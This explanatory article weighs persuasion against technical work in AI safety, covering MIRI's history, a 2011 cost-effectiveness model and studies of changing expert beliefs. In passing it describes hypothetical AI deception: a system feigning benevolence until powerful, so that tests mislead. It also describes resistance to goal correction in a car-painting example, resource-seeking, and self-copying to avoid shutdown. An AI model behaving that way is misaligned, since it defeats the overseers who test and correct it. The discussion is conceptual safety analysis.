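# Whether persuading others about AI safety is a good use of a safety researcher's time

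## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe can work on the technical problem of building systems that behave well, or they can try to change what other people believe and do about the danger. Whether such persuasion is a good use of a safety researcher's time has been in dispute since about 2011, when people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, began to make rough numerical estimates of its value. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

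The institute had tried both persuasion and technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it in 2000, spent part of his time from 2006 to 2012 on what MIRI now calls field-building. He wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the web forum LessWrong. The institute also helped to found and run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the Summit at the end of 2012, and the institute gave up its old name to avoid confusion between the two (MIRI, 2013). A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a shift in focus from "movement-building" to technical research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later reviewed MIRI's work, gives much the same chronology. So the organisation that first posed the question decided in favour of technical work, for its own staff at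 that date.

### Friendly AI, and why it might not come by default

In those years the goal was called "friendly AI". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for people. "Friendly" is a technical term here, which the 2013 text of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* glosses as "safe and useful", and it doesn't refer to a pleasant manner. By 2010 the definition had a second condition. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) also called for the system's benevolent motives to remain stable while it rewrote and improved itself. Later writers mostly say "aligned" or "safe" AI and mean roughly the same thing, a very capable system whose goals are reliably good for people.

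Such a thing would not come about by itself, for two reasons. First, a program contains only what its makers put there or cause it to learn. Human kindness took millions of years to evolve and depends on a lot of specialised brain machinery, and the 2001 introduction argues that nothing like it will appear in source code unless somebody builds it. Second, intelligence does not bring good motives with it. Yudkowsky at first assumed that it did, and the institute originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, but he changed course after looking into the matter. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) states the later position that a machine can search for good plans for any goal, so an observer cannot infer its goal from its ability.

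Goals that look harmless then become a problem. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of a machine whose only aim is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. If it were capable enough, it would, without any malice, want the energy and materials that people live on, and it would expect people to object. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that a system like this might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since people who saw through it would switch it off. If it did, tests on a weak version would mislead the testers.

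Correcting the goal afterwards may not be possible either. In an example from the 2001 introduction, a car factory's AI has the fixed, final goal of painting cars green, and the managers decide that they want red. The AI can predict that with the new goal it would paint fewer cars green, which is worse by its present goal, so it resists the change. The remedy is for the AI to treat its goals from the start as uncertain guesses about what its programmers intended, and to revise those guesses when the programmers tell it more.

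All of this concerns an imagined agent that pursues a goal with great competence. The argument came from first principles, and some readers objected. One LessWrong commenter complained that the institute had little to offer beyond a few papers short on mathematical rigour. Another thought it odd to treat failure as the default when engineers have a decent safety record. The economic part of the case depends least on the imagined agent. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that companies and governments gain more from being first than from being careful, whatever the machine turns out to be like.

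The institute's people changed their minds about how much extra effort a friendly AI would take. The 2001 introduction describes the effort as small compared with that of creating AI at all. Ten years later, Yudkowsky wrote that friendly AI might need a completely different set of techniques, which the person on course to build the dangerous kind might not be good enough to develop. He was commenting on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, the LessWrong post that made the first calculation of what persuasion is worth. Persuading developers to make the effort is most of the job if safety is a modest addition, but it is not enough if safety is a harder problem than AI itself, because a developer who sincerely cares may still be unable to solve it.

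### The working vocabulary

*Direct technical work* is research or engineering that aims to make AI systems safe. One example is looking for programs that can modify themselves and still keep their goals, a line of research that Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to seed in 2010.

*Persuasion* is any deliberate attempt to change what others believe or do about AI risk. It includes public campaigns as well as private conversations, such as a researcher telling a colleague over lunch why a planned system worries her. It overlaps with technical work, because a good technical paper also persuades. One commenter on the 2011 post suspected that papers one step removed from the subject, such as a paper on the stability of a particular goal system, might convince computer scientists better than papers on the dangers of AI.

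*Field-building* means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people who work on AI safety. Some funders call it capacity-building. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs in the field. Field-building usually involves persuasion, but some of the work, such as renting offices, does not.

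A *safer design* is a choice in how a developer builds, trains or releases an AI system that lowers the risk of serious harm, such as giving the car-painting machine a goal it will let people revise. The *safety cost*, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the money, time or performance the developer gives up for a safer design. If a company's safety checks make every answer slower and more expensive, the usual worry is that a rival who skips the checks will undercut it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a forum post of June 2026, proposes reserving the expensive treatment for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If that treatment cost ten times as much as the ordinary kind and covered exactly 1% of tasks, the total bill would rise by only 9%. The scheme depends on someone being able to identify those tasks in advance.

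The *counterfactual effect* of an action is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full-time on AI safety. Many of them would have done so anyway. If one in ten of them joined because of the courses, BlueDot's counterfactual effect is about 100 careers. The one in ten is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share. The same reasoning applies to technical work. If a researcher runs an experiment that a colleague would have run next month, the counterfactual effect is getting the result a month sooner.

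Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, divided the work differently in 2012. In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* he classed earning money and building a community as "meta-work", and counted both research and political action as "direct work". He also warned that people who do only meta-work for a while have a good chance of never doing anything else, which matters for anyone considering persuasion. He suggested that people doing only meta-work donate a small sum, such as $15 a month, to the other kinds of work.

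### Who can be persuaded, and what follows if they are

A researcher can address five main audiences, each with control over different things. Other AI researchers choose designs, and the 2011 proposal was to reach them through a hundred good papers in the journals they read. Students choose careers. One commenter thought that a safety message to graduate students could change the direction of the whole field if advanced AI was a long way off, but that influencing people would be much less useful if it was close. Company leaders decide what gets built and how fast. Another commenter wanted to address managers and directors rather than engineers, since no engineer builds such a system alone. Officials write rules and distribute public money. Members of the public vote, sign petitions and buy products. Muehlhauser and Bostrom would add philanthropists, who fund much of the remaining work.

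Persuading someone about AI safety can make the world safer only if they act on it, which they could do in four ways. The first is to do safety work themselves. One reader of the 2011 post saw this as the main benefit, because universities have far more clever people than the institute would ever employ and already have ways of paying them to study what interests them. Yudkowsky's blogging had a related purpose. His technical team had two people at the time, and a participant in the discussion described the blog and a planned book on rationality as tools for recruiting the rest of the team.

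On the second route, a developer adopts a safer design. This works only if such a design exists and the developer will accept what it sacrifices for safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell summarized the institute's reasoning, including two uses for a theory of friendliness. Its discoverers could build the AI themselves, or they could spread the theory so that others would be more likely to build safely. The second use is persuasion that depends on earlier technical work. One defender of the 2011 proposal conceded this dependence, saying that a safety-conscious developer would hand the project over to specialists in friendliness, who would have to exist first.

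The third route is for the developer to slow down or stop, which requires restraint but no new technique. A workshop participant objected that unless nearly everyone is convinced, the result is a modest delay until someone who isn't concerned succeeds.

The fourth is to use the law to make others choose the safer design or slow down, which answers that objection if the law reaches everyone who matters. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, argued for this early. He called the institute's neglect of the political process "a fundamental error" in a critique that Yudkowsky (2003) quoted in his reply on a mailing list. The institute stayed doubtful, and Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. In 2012 Muehlhauser knew of no group campaigning for regulation of advanced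 AI.

### Whether and when

People who argue about these routes often mean different things by success. They may be referring to whether the first very capable AI is safe or to when it arrives. Persuasion can change when that AI arrives without changing whether it is safe.

A little notation helps. Let D be the year in which somebody will finish a dangerous AI, and S the year in which a safe design becomes available. (A forecast of when AI reaches some stated level of ability is called a timeline.) In this simplified picture things go well if S comes before D and whoever is in the lead uses the safe design. Now suppose that a persuader gets every leading developer to pause for *d* years. The pause changes whether things go well only if

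D < S ≤ D + *d*,

that is, if the safe design becomes ready during the pause. With dangerous AI ten years off and a safe design thirteen years off, a one-year pause moves the disaster from year ten to year eleven, and a four-year pause prevents it. If nobody is working on a safe design, S never comes and no pause is long enough. The extra years still have some value to the people who live through them, but that is a smaller good than survival.

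The routes affect different parts of this picture. Slowing down delays D. Converts who take up safety work bring S forward. Adoption matters once a safe design exists, and a law can delay D or require adoption. Yudkowsky's 2011 claim that persuading academics only gains time, and not very much of it, is about D. The readers who replied that academics would work on the problem themselves were talking about S, so both could be right.

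If one developer holds back, the length of the delay depends on how far ahead it is. A commenter in 2011 offered the atomic bomb as a guide. The first five powers to build it did so in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so if the leader had stopped short, the bomb might have been delayed by about four years. The comparison is loose because the later programmes learned from the first, and the same commenter noted that near-simultaneous discovery is also common in science.

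S and D are not independent, either. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that learning how to reduce the risks would get easier as advanced AI came closer. If so, a year's pause with nearly dangerous systems available to study is worth more than a year's pause long before such systems exist. Muehlhauser also reports a view opposed to his own, held by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt in 2012, that advanced AI would be safest if it came sooner.

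### How the setting has changed

The 2011 proposal began from the observation that very few AI researchers took safety seriously. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe" until quite recently. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time on these risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Much of the research now happens inside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, or at nonprofits close to them. The companies' leaders warn of catastrophe themselves, and in 2026 some of them called for a slower pace. According to Transformer, they also tend to argue that they must build the technology quickly because somebody worse will otherwise build it first.

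A persuader rarely needs to tell a frontier developer's chief executive that AI could be dangerous. The harder task is getting the company to accept a safety burden that its rivals may not accept. Yudkowsky had already remarked in 2011 that it is easy to be "concerned about safety".

The change also affects the other side of the comparison, because companies now do some safety work for their own reasons. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, argues that an outsider who does the same sort of work usually changes the overall outcome little, while policy advocacy or more ambitious technical approaches change it more. The post does not dismiss safety jobs at the companies, since it matters that the people in them care about the real problem and not only about scores on a safety metric.

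Researchers who take those jobs may find it harder to speak in public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and posts before publication and commented mostly on how they would look. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's future benefits faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides.

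## An early estimate of the return on persuasion

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 LessWrong post, models how much each dollar spent convincing AI researchers to take safety seriously would reduce existential risk from unfriendly AI, meaning the risk that it kills everyone or does something about as bad. A couple of participants in the Rationality Minicamp, a short workshop attended by people around the Singularity Institute, drafted the model after a group discussion about comparing strategies by risk reduced per dollar. The institute never endorsed it, as a commenter pointed out. The model has only three inputs, so a reader can check every step, and commenters found gaps that any later estimate has to fill.

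### The model and its arithmetic

Suppose that any very capable AI would come from a key insight by one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, and that humanity would survive if that researcher takes safety seriously and not otherwise. The chance of surviving the first such AI would then equal the fraction of researchers who take safety seriously, and each researcher persuaded to do so would raise it by the same amount.

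The next step is to estimate the cost of persuading one researcher. Blog posts had already persuaded the easiest people, and the hardest would need years of friendship with someone who cared about AI safety. The writer thought many researchers fell in between and would be persuaded if machine learning and computer science journals published many good safety papers by many different authors. Nobody had written those papers, and no organisation had the staff or money to produce many of them, so the first dollars spent would not run into diminishing returns.

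Let A be the probability that an AI will be created, R the fraction of researchers whom a hundred good papers would convince, and C the cost of one really good paper. The reduction in existential risk per dollar is then

A × R / (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹.

The $100,000 is the cost of employing a graduate student for a year, including recruitment and management, so the writer assumed one really good paper per student per year. The whole programme costs $10 million and lowers the risk of extinction by three percentage points.

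Multiplying by the 7 billion people then alive gives 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The post's figure is "a little over two", which is a slip by a factor of ten. As a check, three per cent of 7 billion is 210 million expected lives, and dividing that by $10 million also gives 21 per dollar, or about five cents a life, without counting anyone born later. Each year a researcher spent on one of these papers would save 2.1 million people in expectation.

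The writer distrusted a number that large and looked for missing factors. Research happens in groups, but it wasn't clear whether this should raise or lower the estimate. A safety culture might also arise without any help, though a young field is easier to influence than an old one. The writer concluded that persuasion was an extraordinarily good deal unless some further factor cut the estimate at least a thousandfold, and found no such factor. The earlier slip also affects this threshold. A thousandfold cut to two lives per dollar gives a price of about $480 a life, but starting from 21 lives per dollar, it takes a ten-thousandfold cut to reach the same price.

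### Where the inputs came from

The post offers no argument for the 10%, and one reader asked where it came from. The same reader noticed that the post defines A as the probability of an AI, while the formula needs the probability of an AI that wipes out humanity if nobody takes precautions and spares it if somebody does. The reader proposed 0.000001% instead, also without an argument. That change divides the result by ten million and raises the cost of saving a life to about $476,000, and the reader said it would be better to build wells in Africa at that price.

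R was a guess too. A reader asked for a historical case in which people had won an academic discipline's attention by funding a batch of papers. The only example offered was the tobacco industry, which had paid the psychologist Hans Eysenck to study whether personality might explain the link between smoking and cancer. Another reader objected that the industry was trying to confuse a subject scientists were already studying, which has little to do with drawing their attention to a neglected one. A third could imagine ten papers arguing that advanced AI is dangerous but wondered what the eleventh would add, and found a hundred papers with one message and one funder "a bit surreal". Papers one step removed from the subject are a fair answer, since they could take up separate technical matters, such as fake network interfaces for containing a system under test. The formula still counts every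 paper equally, regardless of its quality or how many came before it.

The evidence on C was better, because people in the thread had tried to fund such papers. A postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute cost about $200,000 for two years, which matches the post's $100,000 a year. But one commenter guessed that only one hire in two or three became a strong contributor on existential risk, which would make a useful year cost two or three times as much. A member of the Oxford institute attributed some of this to a shortage of unrestricted money, which forced its staff to seek academic grants for less relevant work. The Singularity Institute's own record was worse. In 2010 it had asked donors to fund a list of papers, and by the next year many were late, one outside author had never delivered, and a conference that had accepted one of them had been cancelled.

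None of this work was quite aimed at the prestigious computer science journals where the hundred papers had to appear. One defender of the plan admitted that the journals' editors saw their topics as narrow and excluded philosophy and futurism. A sceptic promised the institute $10 for every peer-reviewed paper on AI safety, and doubted having to pay even once in the next fifty years. Another reader promptly suggested a conference paper due out that year as a candidate.

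### Concern and competence

Yudkowsky, who had not been at the discussion, disputed the assumption that a researcher who takes safety seriously will build a safe system. He suspected that friendly AI needs techniques this researcher cannot develop. If he was right, persuasion can at most get the researcher to retire, which is hard to ask of someone in love with an "incredibly good idea".

Even if persuasion stopped the first researcher, the next in line would destroy the world instead, and if that one were persuaded too, the third would. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. The only good outcome is the ace of hearts, a friendly AI, and the people working on it need to finish first. If convincing the first builder were enough, he wrote, he would put practically all his effort into publicity and academia instead of trying to assemble a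 team.

Yudkowsky and the writer disagreed about how far a safe design is from the one the builder already has. One defender of the model, who expected a careful builder to call in friendliness specialists, accepted that it overestimated the return, but thought the error was less than orders of magnitude. That view is hard to maintain for 2011, when there were only a handful of specialists and they had no design to offer. Yudkowsky's objection weakens as usable precautions accumulate, since adopting a precaution takes much less ability than inventing one.

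Another participant in the workshop raised the possibility that cheap and simple measures would be enough to make the AI safe. In that case, any group sophisticated enough to build the AI would probably start taking those measures by itself once it saw that it was making real progress. Persuasion therefore does least when safety is very easy, because the builders would be careful anyway, and when safety is very hard, because care isn't enough. It is mostly valuable in the cases in between.

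One sceptic in the thread took the optimistic half of this further and doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine could fail to see the danger. The reply was that being aware of a risk is a poor guide to being able to handle it. Most researchers may well know that their work carries risks but never think about them long enough to begin on a solution.

### The wrong person in the lead

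The random draw also overstates the chance that a cautious project wins. Companies and armies compete, and a project that trades safety for speed, or whose members have deceived themselves about its safety, is more likely to finish first. The workshop participant who raised this gave no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose 30% of projects are cautious, they move at half the speed of the others, and a project's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. The cautious projects then win 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%, of the time, compared with 30% in the model. At a tenth of the speed, they win about 4% of the time.

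The draw also assumes that one person will have a single decisive insight. One reader expected progress to be more like that in data compression, with some easy gains at first and then a long period of diminishing ones. Another replied that most of the benefit would then disappear, because no one person would ever be in a position to hold back the decisive idea.

Not everyone who accepts an argument acts on it. One commenter suspected that people who found R = 30% plausible were imagining researchers who merely agree that safety matters, then assuming that all of them would act like the most committed convert. The commenter who disowned the model on the institute's behalf argued that convincing 30% of AI researchers would raise the chance of survival by much less than 30%, since avoiding a disaster also takes sanity and know-how, and researchers are not the only people involved. A reader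 who thought company managers were a better target than researchers doubted that warnings would influence them much, because corporations are "just not that risk-averse". This reader preferred systems that track companies' reputations.

A more recent post, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, lists ways in which an organisation can act irresponsibly despite its members' good intentions. Its leaders can promote people with convenient views, or give safety teams resources according to how much they increase profits. Employees can also sort themselves into teams by belief and rarely talk to other teams. The post doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that a company where most people are worried may still not be careful. The number of people persuaded is therefore not enough to predict what their employer will build.

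### Converts who do the research

The best answer to Yudkowsky was that university researchers could work on his ace of hearts themselves. Its proponent said openly that this depends on having rigorous arguments that the problem is real, and on having interesting questions on which an ordinary researcher can make incremental progress. The post's defender thought that academics could do much of the missing work if they considered it worthwhile. Others added that persuasion might bring money and good people to Yudkowsky's own team, and could be a necessary step towards having a team at all.

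This fixes the model's worst fault, which is that a convert who retires leaves the field open to the next builder. If the convert publishes a useful result instead, the next builder can use it. But the people with experience of hiring academics were cautious about how many would switch. One of them said it is hard to get academics to pursue a research agenda other than their own, which was also why the Oxford institute's newer hires did not match its founder. A hundred papers might change what researchers say about AI risk far more than what they work on. The traction may also depend on the kind of paper. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI representative reported that technical research gained far more traction among academics than strategic research did.

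### How far the figure falls

A commenter called GuySrinivasan put what they called crazy numbers on the objections. The first discount reflects the chance that if one builder is persuaded to stop, another will take their place. GuySrinivasan gave a 1% chance that nobody else would think of the key insight before friendly AI was ready, and a 10% chance that a careless rival would have even odds of thinking of it in time. In the remaining 89% of cases, others would soon have the idea anyway, so each person persuaded gains a couple of years at best, which GuySrinivasan valued as a fraction of fifty years. The three cases contributed 0.02, 0.065 and 0.048, or 0.133 in all. The first two terms are a little higher than the stated chances imply (1% of the full value is 0.01), but correcting them leaves the total at about a tenth. GuySrinivasan also allowed a 35% chance that friendly AI is either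 impossible or vastly harder than the dangerous kind, which brings the estimate to 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.65 × 0.133 = 0.0935, a discount of about a factor of ten.

The second discount is for the chance that caution works. GuySrinivasan first put this at 10% to 50%, partly because a careful researcher might confide in a careless collaborator. After reading Yudkowsky's reply, GuySrinivasan estimated that perhaps 2% of converts would have a 50% chance of succeeding, 10% would have a 10% chance, and the other 88% would have about a 1% chance. The average is just under 3%, a discount of roughly thirtyfold.

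| Discounts applied | Expected lives per dollar | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrected arithmetic) | 21 | $0.05 |
| Another builder follows (÷ 10) | 2.1 | $0.48 |
| The same, and caution works half the time | 1.05 | $0.95 |
| The same, and caution works one time in ten | 0.21 | $4.80 |
| The same, and caution works about 3% of the time | 0.07 | $14 |

By coincidence, the first discount brings the corrected figure down to the one in the post. Together, the two discounts come to a factor of three hundred, short of the thousand the writer was looking for. GuySrinivasan also considered an effect in the other direction, where the subject becomes respectable once 30% are convinced and the share then rises to 80%, but thought it worth only a factor of about 1.5. Another reader would have put the entire thousandfold penalty on caution. Care protects a laboratory from acid or a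 virus because there is one well-understood danger, whereas a general AI could look for countless ways around its keepers and would need to succeed only once. With that penalty in place of the 3%, and the factor of ten kept, saving a life costs about $480.

The $480 figure is little help in choosing between persuasion and technical work, because almost anything looks like a bargain when its effect is multiplied by A and by 7 billion. After the 300-fold discount, a year spent writing one of the papers removes one part in 100,000 of the danger. A year of direct technical work would be just as good if it had a one in 100,000 chance of averting the disaster, and nobody can tell by intuition whether the chance is that or a tenth of it. The participant who thought the model too favorable to persuasion believed that its assumptions were also too favorable to a small team building friendly AI "in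 a basement". A reader asked whether anyone had run the same calculation for direct work on friendly AI or for worldwide regulation, and nobody in the thread had.

One commenter concluded that a simple model can be wrong by many orders of magnitude even after very smart people at a rationality workshop have examined it and thought it sound enough to post. That is fair, although posting the model let strangers find its errors within one comment thread.

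### The chain of probabilities

The objections fit together if each one becomes a factor in a product. For the route in which a persuaded builder takes care, the reduction in risk is

A × b × a × k × h × n,

where each factor is a probability that takes the earlier ones as given.

| Factor | In the post | In the comments |
|---|---|---|
| A: someone builds an AI that destroys humanity unless its builder prevents it | 0.1 | 0.00000001 |
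| b: the campaign changes the mind of whoever turns out to be that builder | 0.3 for 100 papers | doubted, no figure |
| a: the builder acts on the new belief | 1 | about 0.03 for a and k together |
| k: the precautions are good enough | 1 | see above; one reader's penalty was 0.001 |
| h: no careless builder does it anyway | 1 | about 0.1 |
| n: the builder would not have been careful without the campaign | 1 | doubted, no figure |

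Dividing by the campaign's budget, or by the years researchers spend on it, gives the return per dollar or per researcher-year. The post gives a figure for the first two factors and sets the other four to 1 without saying so. Because the factors are multiplied, small differences of opinion about each one can change the result a lot. If all four are one half, about 6% of the original value remains, and if all four are one tenth, a ten-thousandth remains.

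Multiplying average guesses can also go wrong when the factors are correlated, as k and n are. Suppose safety is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, precautions work 90% of the time (k), but only 10% of builders would have neglected them without persuasion (n). If it is hard, the figures are reversed. The product k × n is 0.09 in both cases, but averaging each factor first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, nearly three times too much.

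The factor n matters more than it did in 2011, because frontier developers now take some precautions voluntarily. Technical work needs the same correction, as *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues.

Converts who take up research need a separate chain of steps, whose value is added to that of the first. This chain keeps A and b, but b now covers anyone able to do the work, not only the eventual builder. The convert then has to change research topics and produce something that others would not have produced in time, and a developer has to adopt it. Some later cost-effectiveness models stop partway along this chain and count years of research instead of lives, which avoids the need to guess A.

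## What changes an expert's or a reader's mind

In the chain of probabilities, *b* is the probability that a person changes their mind, and *a* is the probability that they then act on the new belief. Since 2011, researchers, forecasters and students have tried to measure these probabilities, mostly *b*, and usually within minutes of the persuasion.

### A few minutes of reading

Short texts appear to work very well on the public, judging by readers' own reports. Noah Wilson, who was taking a BlueDot Impact course, gave 100 Americans one of four short pieces on catastrophic risk from AI: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of why AI systems take their goals literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Participants spent about three minutes reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned than before, and about as many said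 they were more in favour of federal regulation. Of the 25 people who read the superintelligence analogy, 13 (52%) said they were moderately or much more concerned.

It is hard to learn much from these figures. Wilson had no comparison group and did not measure concern beforehand, so the result rests on readers' own reports of a change, made right after they read a text clearly meant to produce one. Twenty of the 100 were friends and family. The effect size of 0.228 (a statistic called Cohen's f) measures how much the results for the four texts differed from each other, √(1.67 × 3 / 96) = 0.228, though Wilson took it as a sign that the reading had moved people moderately. It would be the same if every reader's concern had risen by an extra point. The difference between the texts was not statistically significant (p = 0.179).

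A better design is to ask people for a probability before and after they read an argument. AI Impacts, a group that also surveys AI researchers, did this with about 570 people and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. In the first round, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, so a reader can rate an argument highly without being moved by it. AI Impacts now blames the counterarguments it printed under each argument. If that is right, a study that shows people only one side overstates the effect on an audience that will eventually hear the other.

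That second point is a problem for an often-cited 2022 pilot on AI researchers. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, and a colleague showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by others in machine learning and ranked a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt highest. The two lowest-ranked essays were more philosophical and are admired by people in AI safety. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

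The series rated highest in the pilot survey is mostly about how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow, and it barely mentions the danger. One reader of the results guessed that a typical researcher would finish the series and carry on as before. Another agreed, and thought the survey should have asked how much each piece changed the respondent's mind. A third suspected that the ratings followed the authors' status, which one could test by swapping the names. The pilot had 28 respondents and no question about belief. It is a fair guide to what researchers will read without irritation, but it doesn't show what changes their beliefs.

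Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to a proper experiment on experts. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a magazine article about AI misuse that left out extinction. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading.

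Concern rose slightly, but not enough for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. Experts reacted about as much to the magazine article as to Aschenbrenner's scenario. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. The survey would probably have detected an effect close to the size Wilson's readers reported, although Wilson's readers, unlike Field's, were not experts.

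### What the experts had not heard of

Five minutes may be too short for somebody who lacks the background, and many AI researchers did lack it. Gates interviewed 97 of them in early 2022, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. In Field's later survey, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, as when the machine working on the Riemann hypothesis wants the energy people live on. For logistic regression, a standard statistical method, it was 2%. (Field's abstract has only 21% of experts having "heard of" instrumental convergence. The body of his paper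 gives 21% as the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. If he is right, persuasion is mostly explanation, and a patient researcher could do a lot of it.

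The evidence for this is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated is 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would produce some correlation on their own because they both know the terms and worry about the risks. Worry can also come first and lead people to read about the subject. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in a larger 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who had thought most about human-level AI were the most concerned, but that pattern can have the same explanation. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field wrote to responded, so his sample may lean towards those who already had an opinion.

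### An evening, and eighty hours

A public lecture gives the speaker more time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a study of one held at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience had the last 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

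Attendees' average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Those who had heard "a little" about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard "a great deal". None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Attendees' initial estimates did not differ significantly by prior knowledge, which counts against Field's explanation, at least in a crowd like this one.

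The audience was unusual. People who attend an evening event about a book with that title already put the risk at about 50%, while the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not follow up with attendees. One of them was the speaker, and they acknowledge that some attendees may have felt pressure to report a higher number after hearing him. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second, and if the unconvinced were likelier to leave early, the reported average rise is too high. The survey offered only seven ranges, so someone whose estimate rose from 59% to 61% counts as moving 20 points.

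The Forecasting Research Institute has tried much longer exchanges. In its first, a tournament in 2022, 169 forecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record at predicting events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. The two sides had exchanged millions of words (Karger, *Forecasting existential risks*, 2023).

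The Forecasting Research Institute then studied AI alone, with fewer participants who each spent more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in spring 2023 in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the experts. The participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

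The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side moved by a fifth of its starting figure. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group came down, but that group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed article on the project.

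Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two sides stayed so far apart, because both could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and they gave similar odds of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. They disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but expected to change their minds if somebody demonstrated a dangerous capability in a real system. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants forecast that settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

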